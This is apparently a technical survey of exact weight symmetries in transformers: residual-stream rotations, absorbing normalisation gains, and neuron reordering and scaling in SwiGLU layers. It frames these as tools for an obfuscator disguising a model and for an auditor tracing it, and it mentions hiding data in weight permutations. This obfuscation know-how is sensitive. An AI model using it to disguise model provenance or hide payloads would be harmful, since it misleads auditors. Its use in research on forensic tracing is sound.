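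The overhead of these matrices is tolerable in *SliceGPT* because it shrinks them along with the rest of the model. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* points out that this overhead scales with the square of the remaining width, so deleting 30% of the coordinates cuts the matrices to 49% of their full size. But the deletion changes the model's function, so the compressed model is an approximation even though the rotations are exact. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), another compression method, also puts rotations on the skip connections.

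*ARO* considers the case where a layer's output is much larger than the stream it joins. The skip connection then hardly matters, so neighbouring layers can use different rotations with only a small error. Its training method did best when only neighbouring layers shared rotations, but an approximate symmetry can be just as useful in training as an exact one, so this result isn't evidence that the symmetry is exact.

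Quantisation methods that avoid extra computation in the residual stream have to use a single rotation for all layers. *PrismQuant* (2026) folds the RMSNorm gains into the reading matrices and fits one rotation to data pooled from all layers, though it acknowledges that the best rotation differs from layer to layer. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) absorbs the gains in the same way and then rotates by a randomised Hadamard matrix. When d is a power of two, every entry of such a matrix is 1/√d or −1/√d, so each new coordinate mixes all the old ones equally. This spreads out the few very large values that make rounding difficult. It would work just as well for obfuscation, because no new coordinate corresponds to a single old one.

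*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also converts LayerNorm to RMSNorm, but to align independently trained GPT-2 models and vision transformers. It uses one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream and notes that this matrix need not be square. A matrix O with m rows and d orthonormal columns, where m is larger than d, places the stream in a wider space without changing the length of its vectors. Because the root mean square now averages over m coordinates, the reading matrices must be multiplied by √(d/m) and ε by d/m. The widened model computes the same function, but its weight matrices have different shapes from the original's.

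### Traces that the conversion leaves

Gain absorption sets every stored gain to one, or to zero in Gemma 2, which multiplies by one plus the stored value (*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, 2025). No trained model has thousands of gains that are all exactly one, so anyone who opens the file can see that it has been processed.

This trace is easy to remove by choosing any new gains D′ without zeros and multiplying the reading matrices by D′⁻¹ on the right. A rotated reading matrix then becomes WDQᵀD′⁻¹, and its factor D′⁻¹ cancels the new gains. Carlini and colleagues used D′ = D, which keeps the original gains. The gains of a normalisation in front of a layer are therefore d free parameters, and absorption is only one way of setting them.

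Converting a LayerNorm model leaves other traces. Its configuration specifies RMSNorm, which would be unusual for a model supposedly related to GPT-2. The converted model may also need new biases. GPT-2's output head has none, so absorbing the last offset creates a bias with one entry for each of the model's 50,257 tokens.

An obfuscator can avoid both by using only rotations that map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. The centred stream still has mean zero after such a rotation, so LayerNorm acts on it exactly as RMSNorm would. The model can keep its LayerNorms, with any nonzero gains D′ and the new offsets D′QD⁻¹β, and it needs no new biases. This restriction gives up very little freedom, because the centred stream has no component along the all-ones direction, and the d − 1 extra parameters of the full rotation group only determine where the rotation sends that direction.

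The empty direction is itself a trace of the conversion. After the rotation it is Q1, and every embedding and every column of every writing matrix is perpendicular to it. In the example above, Q1 = (−0.2, 1.4, 1), which is perpendicular to both (1.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, −1). To check for such a vector, an auditor can place the embeddings and all the writing matrices side by side and compute the smallest singular value, which is zero if the vector exists, or slightly larger because of rounding. There is no reason for training with RMSNorm to leave one direction completely empty. The obfuscator cannot fill it, because anything a layer wrote there would count toward RMSNorm's root mean square.

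The converted model also responds differently to further weight changes. In the example, adding 3 to every coordinate of the vector from the earlier layer leaves the LayerNorm model's output at 7.04 but lowers the converted model's output to 5.91. A fine-tuning update for the original model therefore needs the same centring, gain absorption and rotation before it works on the converted one.

### Tied embeddings

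Many smaller models save memory by using one matrix E for both the embeddings and the output head. Each row of E is the embedding of one token. A rotation alone keeps the matrix shared, since it turns both copies into EQᵀ. Absorbing the gains breaks the sharing, because the output head must become ED while the embeddings remain E. *ARO* treats the embeddings and the head as interchangeable, which is correct for the RMSNorm without gains in its derivation but not for most trained models.

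Untying the two matrices makes the file larger. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 2,048, the separate head adds about 263 million parameters to a model of 1.24 billion.

Putting new gains into the last normalisation does not repair the tie in general. The head would be EDQᵀD′⁻¹, and it has to equal EQᵀ. Since E has full column rank in practice, this means

QDQᵀ = D′.

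The right side is diagonal, so Q can mix two coordinates only if their gains in the last normalisation are equal. If all those gains differ, Q must be a signed permutation. Sweeney shows that tied embeddings stay tied under signed permutations. The last normalisation is therefore enough to rule out general rotations in a tied model, even though the obfuscator could correct all the others.

An obfuscator who accepts the separate head has a worse problem. The file now contains the embeddings F = EQᵀ and the head H = EDQᵀ, and these satisfy

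H = F · QDQᵀ.

An auditor can solve this equation for QDQᵀ by least squares, without the original model. The eigenvalues of that matrix are the original gains of the last normalisation, and if those are distinct, its eigenvectors are the columns of Q, up to order and sign. The auditor can then undo the rotation throughout the model, leaving only a signed permutation to find. Equal gains leave some coordinates mixed, and nearly equal ones make the eigenvectors sensitive to rounding. Inventing new gains for the last normalisation doesn't stop the auditor, who can read them from the file and multiply them back in.

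Llama 3.1 8B has a separate output head from the start. This method does not apply to it because its embeddings and head are too unrelated, so rotation disguises it much better than it disguises the smaller models in its family, which tie the two.

### Gains that no reading matrix can absorb

In Gemma 2, a layer's output passes through another RMSNorm before it joins the stream. If the writing matrix produces a, the model adds D_o N(a), where D_o holds the extra norm's own learned gains. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirmed this while splitting the stream into the contributions of its layers. The median relative error in the sum of the contributions was 0.94 when the calculation left out the extra normalisation and 8 × 10⁻⁸ when it was included.

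These gains sit between a normalisation and an addition. Moving them forward past the addition would also scale the rest of the stream, and moving them backward past the normalisation fails because RMSNorm doesn't commute with unequal scaling. Adding a correcting matrix to the skip connection would again change the architecture.

It is still possible that some clever change of the writing matrix and the gains together would work. Suppose that the stream turns by Q, the writing matrix W becomes PW, and the gains become D_o′. The layer must now add the rotated version of its old contribution, so

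D_o′ N(Pa) = Q D_o N(a) for every a.

Assume that the gains are nonzero and that a can point in any direction, which is reasonable for a feed-forward layer with more neurons than the stream has coordinates. Both sides must have the same direction for every a, so D_o′P is a multiple of QD_o. Comparing lengths shows that P is an orthogonal matrix times a positive number, and the normalisation cancels that number. With the number set to one, P = D_o′⁻¹QD_o, and the condition PPᵀ = I becomes

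Q D_o² Qᵀ = D_o′².

The right side is again diagonal, so Q can mix two coordinates only if their output gains have the same size. If all the sizes differ, Q is a signed permutation.

Ignoring ε, the vectors D_o N(a) form an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the coordinate axes. Changing the gains can stretch or shrink the ellipsoid along those axes but cannot tilt it, as a general rotation does.

A model with L blocks has 2L of these output normalisations, and all of them restrict the same Q. In Gemma 2 2B, whose width is 2,304, they remove the 2,653,056 free parameters that rotations of the stream would otherwise have. Two coordinates could still mix if their output gains had equal sizes in every layer. Sweeney's census found no such pairs among the gains of five models, but none of the five normalises its layer outputs, so the result for Gemma 2 assumes, plausibly, that its gains are just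 as varied.

The output normalisation adds some small symmetries. Scaling a writing matrix by a positive factor changes the output only through ε, and flipping the sign of one of its rows together with that row's output gain changes nothing. These changes are independent for each layer.

Gemma 3 also normalises both the input and the output of each layer. OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs, so its reading matrices act on the unnormalised stream and on their own would allow any invertible change of coordinates. The last normalisation before the output head reduces this to orthogonal matrices, up to an overall scale, and the gains on the layer outputs reduce it further to signed permutations. The original OLMo's LayerNorms had no gains, so centring alone was enough to free every rotation.

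In any architecture, including Gemma 2, a model can rotate an input at run time by applying Q after the normalisation and cancelling it with Qᵀ in the reading matrix. This requires an additional multiplication. An exact weight symmetry has to produce the rotated vector from the stored weights alone, which Gemma 2's output gains prevent. The rotation tests in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) include Gemma-2-2B, with one learned rotation shared by the inputs of all the query, key, value, gate and up matrices. These tests rotate inputs rather than the stream, so they don't contradict this limit.

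Software that identifies gains by name can absorb them into the wrong matrices. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* points out that "post_attention_layernorm" is the normalisation before the feed-forward layer in Llama and Qwen, but the one after the attention layer in Gemma 2. A script written for Llama would multiply Gemma 2's attention output gains into the gate and up matrices and break the model. It is safer to check whether the model has separate normalisations before and after the feed-forward layer, and this check also works for newer open models. OLMo 2 would need a slightly different check because it has only the normalisation after that layer.

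Gains also often cannot move in diffusion transformers, which generate images, because adaptive normalisations compute them afresh for each input, for instance from the current denoising step. *KroQuant* (2026) compared normalisations under a random rotation of 64 coordinates. RMSNorm's output matched to within about two parts in a million, while LayerNorm and the adaptive normalisations were off by amounts of order one. The conversion repairs LayerNorm because its gains are fixed numbers, but no fixed reading matrix can absorb gains that change with the input.

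## Which changes to a feed-forward layer are exact under ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU?

An exact change to the residual stream's coordinates does not change the values of a feed-forward layer's hidden neurons. The neurons have their own symmetries, which an obfuscator can choose separately for each layer and combine with any change to the stream or to attention.

### Layers without a gate

An ungated layer is a sum over its neurons,

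y = W_2 act(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Σ_j a_j act(w_j · x + b_j) + b_2,

where row w_j of W_1 holds the input weights of neuron j, b_j is its bias, and column a_j of W_2 holds its output weights. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so one can reorder the neurons under any activation, as long as each keeps its own w_j, b_j and a_j. A layer with d_ff neurons has d_ff! orders.

ReLU also allows rescaling. Because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for every c > 0, multiplying w_j and b_j by c and dividing a_j by c leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one independent positive factor per neuron, in addition to the reorderings. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that an activation with this scaling property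 for all positive c must have the form δ|z| + mz, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. ReLU is the case δ = m = 1/2.

GELU and SiLU look like ReLU with a rounded corner. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The rounding has a fixed width, so scaling the input does not scale the output by the same factor. SiLU(2) is 1.762, while twice SiLU(1) is 1.462. Kim left GELU layers out of the rescaling experiments for this reason.

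Perhaps some correction other than 1/c would work. Suppose that SiLU(cz) = ρ SiLU(z) for every z. The power series of SiLU starts

SiLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − …,

so the terms in z require ρ = c and the terms in z² require ρ = c². Both hold only if c is 1, or 0, which would erase the neuron. This rules out sign changes as well as rescaling. The series of GELU also has nonzero terms in z and z², so the same argument applies. An ungated GELU or SiLU layer is left with reordering alone.

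### The rules for SwiGLU

In a gated layer, each neuron has a row g_j of the gate matrix, a row u_j of the up matrix and a column a_j of the down matrix. (Here g_j is not a normalisation gain.) The layer computes

y = Σ_j a_j act(g_j · x)(u_j · x).

SwiGLU is a gated feed-forward layer that uses SiLU as its activation. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

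Reordering the neurons in a SwiGLU layer is also exact, as long as each neuron's gate row, up row and down column move together. Moving only the gate rows would pair gates with other neurons' up values.

The up row enters the formula as a factor with no activation around it, so multiplying u_j by any nonzero number c and dividing a_j by c leaves the output unchanged. Li and Shen and Sweeney both give this rule. The number c can be negative, unlike the scaling factor for ReLU. If the up projection has a bias, it must also be multiplied by c.

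The gate row cannot be rescaled in this way. Multiplying g_j by c changes SiLU(g_j · x) to SiLU(c g_j · x). The power series of SiLU shows that the new function is not a constant multiple of the old one unless c = 1, so neither the up row nor the down column can correct for the change.

Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, writes the rules together as

W_gate′ = P W_gate, W_up′ = D P W_up, W_down′ = W_down P⁻¹ D⁻¹,

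where P is a permutation matrix and D a diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. Koike-Akino wanted versions of a model that compress better, and used only powers of two for the scaling. Multiplying a stored number by a power of two changes its exponent and leaves its digits alone, so it causes no rounding unless the number leaves the format's range. Sign flips are equally safe.

The gate rows are fixed only under changes inside the layer. Rotating the residual stream rotates all of them together, and changing the gains of the preceding normalisation rescales their entries. But once those gains are multiplied into the gate matrix, no exact change can alter the length of any gate row, which makes the lengths useful for tracing the model.

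A SwiGLU neuron's gate row can't be rescaled exactly because the activation's parameter β is fixed. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which introduced SwiGLU, defines the activation as z/(1 + e^(−βz)) and sets β to 1 in the transformer layer. If every neuron had its own learned β, multiplying its gate row by c and dividing both β and its down column by c would leave the layer's output unchanged.

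Up-down scaling makes some common measurements arbitrary. A gated neuron adds its output vector to the stream on some inputs and subtracts it on others. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) notes that flipping the signs of the up and down weights together preserves this behaviour, so which of the two counts as positive activation is a convention. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that rescaling can put gradient-based importance scores into any order without changing the function. Its theorem covers the up and down weights of SwiGLU neurons if their gradients are nonzero. The length of u_j is also arbitrary, but its product with the length of a_j does not depend on the scaling.

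### A worked example

Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has gate row (1, 0), up row (1, 1) and down column (2, −1). For the input x = (1, 2), its gate projection is 1 and its up projection is 3.

| Change | SiLU of gate value | Up value | Product | Down column | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 3 | 2.193 | (2, −1) | (4.39, −2.19) |
| Up row times −2, down column divided by −2 | 0.731 | −6 | −4.386 | (−1, 0.5) | (4.39, −2.19) |
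| Gate row doubled, down column halved | 1.762 | 3 | 5.285 | (1, −0.5) | (5.28, −2.64) |
| Gate row and down column change sign | −0.269 | 3 | −0.807 | (−2, 1) | (1.61, −0.81) |
| Gate and up rows swapped | 2.858 | 1 | 2.858 | (2, −1) | (5.72, −2.86) |

Only the second row of the table reproduces the original output. Dividing the down column by 2.41 instead of 2 would repair the third row for this input, because SiLU(2) is 2.41 times SiLU(1). But the required divisor depends on the gate value. It is 2.09 when the gate value is 3, 0.89 when it is −1 and 0.10 when it is −3. For large positive gate values, the divisor approaches 2 because SiLU is almost the identity there, so doubling the gate row and halving the down column nearly preserves the neuron's contribution to the output.

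### Why the neurons cannot rotate

The residual stream of an RMSNorm model can be rotated freely once the RMSNorm gains are absorbed. Bento and Seabra wanted to rotate the neurons of a SwiGLU layer in the same way, but found two obstacles, either of which would prevent it.

The first obstacle is the activation, which acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the vector (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.414), and applying SiLU then gives (0, 1.138). Applying SiLU first and then rotating gives (0, 1.034).

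The other obstacle to rotating the hidden units is the elementwise product. Suppose the activated gate values are (2, 1) and the up values are (1, 3), so their product is (2, 3). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (−1.41, 2.83), whose product is (−1, 6), but rotating the original product gives (−0.71, 3.54). Rotation therefore fails even in a gated layer with no activation function.

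A short argument covers every other matrix too. Let the gate matrix become A W_gate, the up matrix B W_up and the down matrix W_down N⁻¹, with A, B and N invertible. Write p for the old gate values and q for the old up values. For the change to be exact at all weights, we need

act(Ap) ⊙ Bq = N(act(p) ⊙ q) for every p and q.

Both sides are linear in q. Comparing what multiplies q_k in coordinate i gives

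B_ik · act((Ap)_i) = N_ik · act(p_k).

Row i of B has a nonzero entry, say in column k. Then act((Ap)_i) depends only on p_k, so the only nonzero entry in row i of A is in column k. Row i of B can't have a second nonzero entry, because act((Ap)_i) would then also have to depend only on a different coordinate of p. All three matrices therefore reorder the neurons in the same way and multiply each by a number. For SiLU and GELU, the number in A must be 1, and the numbers in B and N must be equal. These are exactly the rules above, so no other matrices work.

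Bento and Seabra could fold the inverse of their rotation into the down matrix, but the rotation has to run on every token. They rotated the neurons in blocks of 64 to limit the computation, but the rotation still made the feed-forward layer 3.2–5.1% slower at the dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

The same limit applies to training methods. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, match each weight matrix's update rule to its symmetries, using rotations for ordinary matrices but only reorderings for the neurons of SwiGLU layers.

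### Other activations and other gates

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* also defines GeGLU, which applies GELU to the gate; ReGLU, which applies ReLU; and a bilinear layer, which has no activation. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), T5 v1.1 and Gemma use a GELU gate. Each factor in the table is paired with its inverse on the neuron's output column, and all six kinds of layer also allow neurons to be reordered.

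| Layer | What one neuron adds | Exact changes besides reordering | Free factors per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ungated | a ReLU(w · x) | Positive factor on w | 1 |
| GELU or SiLU, ungated | a GELU(w · x) or a SiLU(w · x) | None | 0 |
| SwiGLU | a SiLU(g · x)(u · x) | Any nonzero factor on u | 1 |
| GeGLU | a GELU(g · x)(u · x) | Any nonzero factor on u | 1 |
| ReGLU | a ReLU(g · x)(u · x) | Any nonzero factor on u, positive factor on g | 2 |
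| Bilinear | a (g · x)(u · x) | Any nonzero factor on u or g, swap of u and g | 2 |

A SwiGLU layer has one free scaling factor per neuron, like a ReLU layer, but it usually has fewer neurons. It has three weight matrices instead of two, so designers cut d_ff by a third when they want to keep the number of weights constant.

The swap in the last row can be made for each neuron separately. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows why an activation on the gate prevents it. Swapping would require act(s)t = act(t)s for all s and t, so act(z)/z would have to be constant and the activation would have to be linear. Breslow also considers applying the activation after the product, as act((g · x)(u · x)). This allows swapping the gate and up rows, or scaling one up and the other down by the same factor, for any activation. But with SiLU or GELU, the output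 column can no longer compensate for a change in the up row alone.

Small changes to the SwiGLU formula can make up-down scaling inexact. OpenAI's gpt-oss models limit the up value to between −7 and 7, then add one to it before multiplying it by the gate value. Rescaling an up row changes which inputs reach those limits, so only reordering the hidden units stays exact.

Many large models replace the single feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller gated layers. Each expert has the same symmetries as any other gated layer, and the experts can be reordered if the rows of the router matrix are reordered to match. Lau and Su also use a symmetry of the router. Adding the same vector to every row of its matrix adds the same number to every expert's score, which affects neither a softmax nor the choice of the highest scores. This gives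 d more free parameters per layer. The shift is not exact in models that compute each expert's score with a separate sigmoid.

### Flipping the sign of a gate

The rules so far cover changes that are exact at all weights. A cleverer change might alter several neurons at once in a way that depends on their weights, and SiLU has an identity that seems to invite this:

SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z.

It holds because 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and 1/(1 + eᶻ) add up to one. GELU and ReLU satisfy it too. Flipping the sign of a gate row therefore gives

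a SiLU(−g · x)(u · x) = a SiLU(g · x)(u · x) − a (g · x)(u · x).

The flipped neuron does its old job except for the last term, which is quadratic in x. Nothing else in the layer can absorb a quadratic term, so other flipped neurons have to cancel it. Flipping the gates of a set F of neurons is exact when

Σ_{j in F} a_j (g_j · x)(u_j · x) = 0 for every x.

Two SwiGLU neurons are enough for negating both gate rows to leave their summed output unchanged. Let one neuron add SiLU(s)t to the output and the other add −SiLU(t)s, where s and t are two linear functions of the input. The second neuron has the first neuron's gate and up rows swapped and its down column negated. At s = 1 and t = 2, their sum is 1.462 − 1.762 ≈ −0.299, with sums computed before rounding. Negating both gate rows gives −0.538 + 0.238 ≈ −0.299. Negating only the first gives −2.299, which differs by exactly st = 2.

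Theiss and colleagues give a similar example for an ungated layer with one input. The three ReLU neurons in

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

draw a tent that rises from zero at −1 to one at 0 and falls back to zero at 1. Changing the sign of all three inputs, biases included, draws the same tent. Each neuron leaves a linear remainder, and the remainders x + 1, −2x and x − 1 sum to zero. No combination of reordering and positive scaling connects the two versions, because every input weight is positive in one and negative in the other. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* sets out to prove that reordering and scaling are complete for ReLU networks, and the tent shows that this can only be true with special weights excluded.

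Such cancellations should not occur by accident. For any fixed set F, the sum above is a polynomial in the weights that is not identically zero, so it vanishes with probability zero when the weights are chosen at random. Accidental cancellation is even less likely in gated layers, because quadratic remainders have many more coefficients to cancel than linear ones.

### Dead, duplicate and always-on neurons

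Neurons that contribute nothing, or that duplicate one another, also allow exact changes that other neurons don't. If a gated neuron's gate row, up row or down column is zero, the other two can take any values without changing the layer's output. This holds for a zero gate row because SiLU(0) = GELU(0) = ReLU(0) = 0. An obfuscator could fill the two free parts with arbitrary numbers.

Suppose that two gated neurons have the same gate row g. Together they add

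SiLU(g · x) (a_1 u_1ᵀ + a_2 u_2ᵀ) x,

so only the matrix in brackets matters. Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix can mix the two up rows, with its inverse on the down columns, just as it could in a value-output pair. For k neurons with the same gate row, this gives k² free parameters instead of k. In an ungated layer, duplicates have the same input weights and bias, and only the sum of their output columns matters.

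Theiss and colleagues also include neurons whose input weights are all zero. These add a constant that the layer's output bias can absorb.

A ReLU neuron can be dead even if none of its weights are zero. Normalisation limits the length of the layer's input vectors, so a sufficiently negative bias keeps the neuron off for every input, and its output column can then take any value. A sufficiently positive bias keeps the neuron on for every input, which makes it linear. Several such neurons can be mixed linearly, with their output weights adjusted to compensate, as long as they all stay on.

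SiLU and GELU are never exactly zero over a whole range of inputs, so a neuron cannot die this way in exact arithmetic. It can happen in 32-bit floating point, where GELU(−15), about −5.5 × 10⁻⁵⁰, rounds to zero.

Someone willing to change d_ff can create exceptions. Splitting a neuron into two with the same gate row preserves the function, as does adding two neurons whose outputs cancel. But both changes alter the shapes of the matrices, so neither is an exact weight symmetry of the original architecture, and the unusual d_ff might attract attention.

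### Is there a completeness proof for SwiGLU?

No published theorem appears to state that reordering and up-down scaling are the only exact symmetries of a SwiGLU layer with generic weights. The closest result is about training. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026), Tran, Bui and colleagues study which functions of the weights are conserved under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), whatever the data. For ungated GELU and SiLU layers, they prove that only constant functions are conserved. For SwiGLU, every conserved quantity is a function of the differences ‖a_j‖² − ‖u_j‖², one per neuron, and none involves the gate.

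That is what one would expect if up-down scaling were the only continuous symmetry, but the theorem lists conserved quantities, not symmetries, so its proof is more useful here. The main lemma says that the functions SiLU(αt) and t SiLU′(αt), taken over several values of α, are linearly independent if the squares α² are distinct and nonzero. If the weights move smoothly without changing the layer's output, differentiating the output for inputs along one coordinate axis gives a weighted sum of these functions that must be zero, so every coefficient must be zero. The gate rows therefore cannot change, and each up row and its down column can only scale by reciprocal factors. This holds at all weights except special ones, such as those with zero entries.

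Discrete changes need a separate argument. The lemma rests on the fact that every even power of z from z² onwards has a nonzero coefficient in the series of SiLU, and this fact also settles the discrete case for layers without biases. Suppose that two such layers agree on all inputs, that no two gate rows within a layer are equal or opposite, and that no row or column is zero. Feed both layers the input tv, where v is a fixed direction and t a small number, and subtract one output from the other. The odd powers of t from t³ onwards then give

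Σ (g · v)^(2m) (u · v) a = 0 for m = 1, 2, 3, …,

where the sum runs over the neurons of both layers and those of the second count negatively.

For almost every v, the numbers (g · v)² differ between any two neurons whose gate rows are neither equal nor opposite. The sum can then be zero for every m only if the neurons cancel in pairs whose gate rows are equal or opposite. Within each pair, (u · v) a must agree at every v, so the up rows and down columns differ only by reciprocal scale factors. The gate signs can still differ, but only if the quadratic remainders of the flipped neurons cancel, which generic weights rule out.

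GELU has nonzero coefficients at the same even powers, so the proof also works for GeGLU. The proof covers the layer in isolation and assumes that arbitrarily small vectors can reach it, which normalisation prevents in practice.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* describes an attack that recovers the weights of a gated layer from its responses. The attack starts by comparing the responses at x and −x. This comparison is informative because, by the sign identity, the layer's output f satisfies f(x) + f(−x) = Σ_j a_j (g_j · x)(u_j · x), which does not involve the activation function. Flipping the sign of g_j reverses neuron j's term in this sum and leaves f(x) − f(−x) unchanged. An attack like this can recover weights only up to the exact symmetries, so a successful one is also evidence that few symmetries exist.

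Researchers have studied ungated layers for longer. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs from the early 1990s that a tanh network's function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips, under certain conditions. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) still offers only a conjecture for a broad class of activations and networks of any depth. Analyzing a transformer's feed-forward layer doesn't require a result for every depth, because each one has a single hidden layer.

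*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) also provides experimental evidence for small ungated networks. It trained several oversized networks to imitate a target network, then clustered their neurons to identify the target's. For a GELU target with 64 neurons trained on handwritten digits, the reconstruction had 8% too many neurons, and the average cosine distance between recovered and true input weights was 0.00014. The paper concludes that GELU neurons can be identified up to a sign and ReLU neurons up to a scale. The unknown sign is the ungated form of the gate flip, since flipping the sign of a neuron's input leaves a linear remainder that the other neurons can absorb.

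## How large is the freedom in real models, and do numerical tests confirm it?

Counting the free parameters across a whole model shows where most of the freedom is. GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B are useful to compare because they differ in every design choice relevant here. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its input and uses LayerNorm and ungated GELU MLPs, while Llama 3 uses rotary embeddings, RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

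### The continuous parameters

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, d_h = 64, d = 768 and d_ff = 3,072. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 32 query heads and 8 key heads per layer, d_h = 128, d = 4,096 and d_ff = 14,336.

| Source of freedom | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key pairs | 589,824 | 32,768 |
| Value-output pairs | 589,824 | 4,194,304 |
| Scaling of neurons | 0 | 458,752 |
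| Shared rotation of the residual stream | 293,761 | 8,386,560 |
| Moving gains into weights | 19,200 | 266,240 |
| Total | 1,492,609 | 13,338,624 |

In GPT-2, each of the 144 heads has 64² free parameters for its queries and keys, and as many for its values and outputs. Llama 3 has 256 key heads, each with 128 free query-key parameters and 128² free value-output parameters. Each of its 458,752 neurons has one scaling factor between its up and down projections, and each of its 65 normalisations has 4,096 gains.

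GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output head, so the last two entries in its column need a correction. General rotations break this sharing when the gains of the last normalisation differ. The 293,761 rotational degrees of freedom therefore exist only if the output head is stored separately, which adds 38.6 million parameters to a model of 124 million. If the matrix stays shared, these rotations no longer count and only 24 of the 25 normalisations have movable gains, so the total is 1,198,080. Llama 3 8B already has a separate head and needs no correction.

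The free parameters make up about 1% of GPT-2 small's weights but only 0.17% of Llama 3 8B's. One reason is that head dimension (d_h) has grown more slowly than model width (d). A value-output pair has d_h² free parameters and 2·d·d_h weights, so its free share is d_h/(2d). These percentages are a poor guide to how well a model can be disguised, because a single well-chosen rotation can change nearly every stored number.

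Without a rotary embedding, Llama 3 8B would have 4,194,304 free query-key parameters instead of 32,768, and 17.5 million free parameters in total. The rotary embedding thus removes almost all the query-key freedom but only 24% of the total. Grouping the heads removes more, since with 32 key and value heads per layer instead of 8, the value-output pairs alone would have 16.8 million free parameters. Nearly two thirds of the model's remaining freedom comes from the shared rotation, which is available only because an obfuscator can correct the reading matrices for the gains.

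Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a Transformer Base model with 110 million parameters. That agrees with the first two rows for GPT-2 small, which sum to 1,179,648, if their model also has 12 layers of 12 heads with d_h = 64. Their figure would then cover only changes inside attention heads, which fits their description of the model's symmetry group as a product of separate groups for each layer. Rotations of the residual stream and movable gains would add more dimensions.

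### Reorderings and signs

Reorderings have no continuous parameters, so a natural measure of the freedom is the number of bits needed to specify one, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible reorderings. Wood and Stringer (2026) give this number for several models in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* because they study hiding data in reorderings. The neuron and stream entries for Llama 3 8B below come from their paper, and the other entries follow from the same formula.

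| What changes order | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 373,970 bits | 5,672,544 bits |
| Attention heads | 346 bits | 1,663 bits |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 6,259 bits | 43,250 bits |

Neuron reorderings account for most of the freedom because each layer's neurons have their own order, whereas the residual stream has one order for the whole model. But reordering the stream moves weights that the other reorderings can't. Wood and Stringer note that an earlier method, which reordered only within layers, moved about 60% of a language model's parameters. Reordering the stream as well moves all of them.

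Llama 3's stream also has 4,096 independent sign choices, and the up rows add another 458,752 because each can have a negative factor. The stream's permutations and signs shouldn't be added to the 8,386,560 rotation parameters, because every signed permutation is an orthogonal matrix. They count separately in models that don't allow general rotations, such as GPT-2 small with its shared embeddings.

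### What the count omits

The largest omission concerns GPT-2. Its mean subtraction allows one free number per column of each writing matrix and one per row of each reading matrix inside the layers, 110,592 in total. Its biases add another 36,864, because the key biases are arbitrary, value biases can be traded against output biases, and the offsets of each layer's normalisations can move into the biases that follow. Llama 3 has none of these freedoms because it has no biases and no mean subtraction.

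Both columns also leave out changes that are only nearly exact, such as rescaling the whole stream, which would be exact if ε were zero. For Llama 3, they also leave out the extra mixing of slow rotary planes that is nearly exact on short texts. Both columns are for generic weights, so a dead or duplicated neuron would add freedom that the table doesn't show.

### Tests of permitted and forbidden changes

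Wang and Wang tested their list of attention symmetries on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, so any differences were as small as rounding error, while forbidden changes produced large errors. They take this as empirical support for the claim that no other symmetries exist, but such a test is much better at confirming that a listed change works than at ruling out unlisted ones. It can show that the forbidden changes they tried fail, but ruling out all others depends on the proof.

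Sweeney randomly reordered the coordinates of the residual stream in seven models, also applying random signs where the model uses RMSNorm, and rewrote the weights to match. Sweeney then ran the original and rewritten versions of each model on five short prompts, or five random images for the vision model ViT-B/16, and recorded the largest difference in any logit. The calculations used 32-bit arithmetic.

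| Model | Change | Largest logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Reordering and signs | 0.000128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reordering and signs | 0.000101 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Reordering and signs | 0.000086 |
| T5-small | Reordering and signs | 0.000076 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reordering and signs | 0.000074 |
| BERT-base | Reordering | 0.000023 |
| ViT-B/16 | Reordering | 0.000004 |
| GPT-2, forbidden | Independent signs | 105.8 |
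| TinyLlama-1.1B with added biases, incomplete | Biases left as they were | 10.1 |

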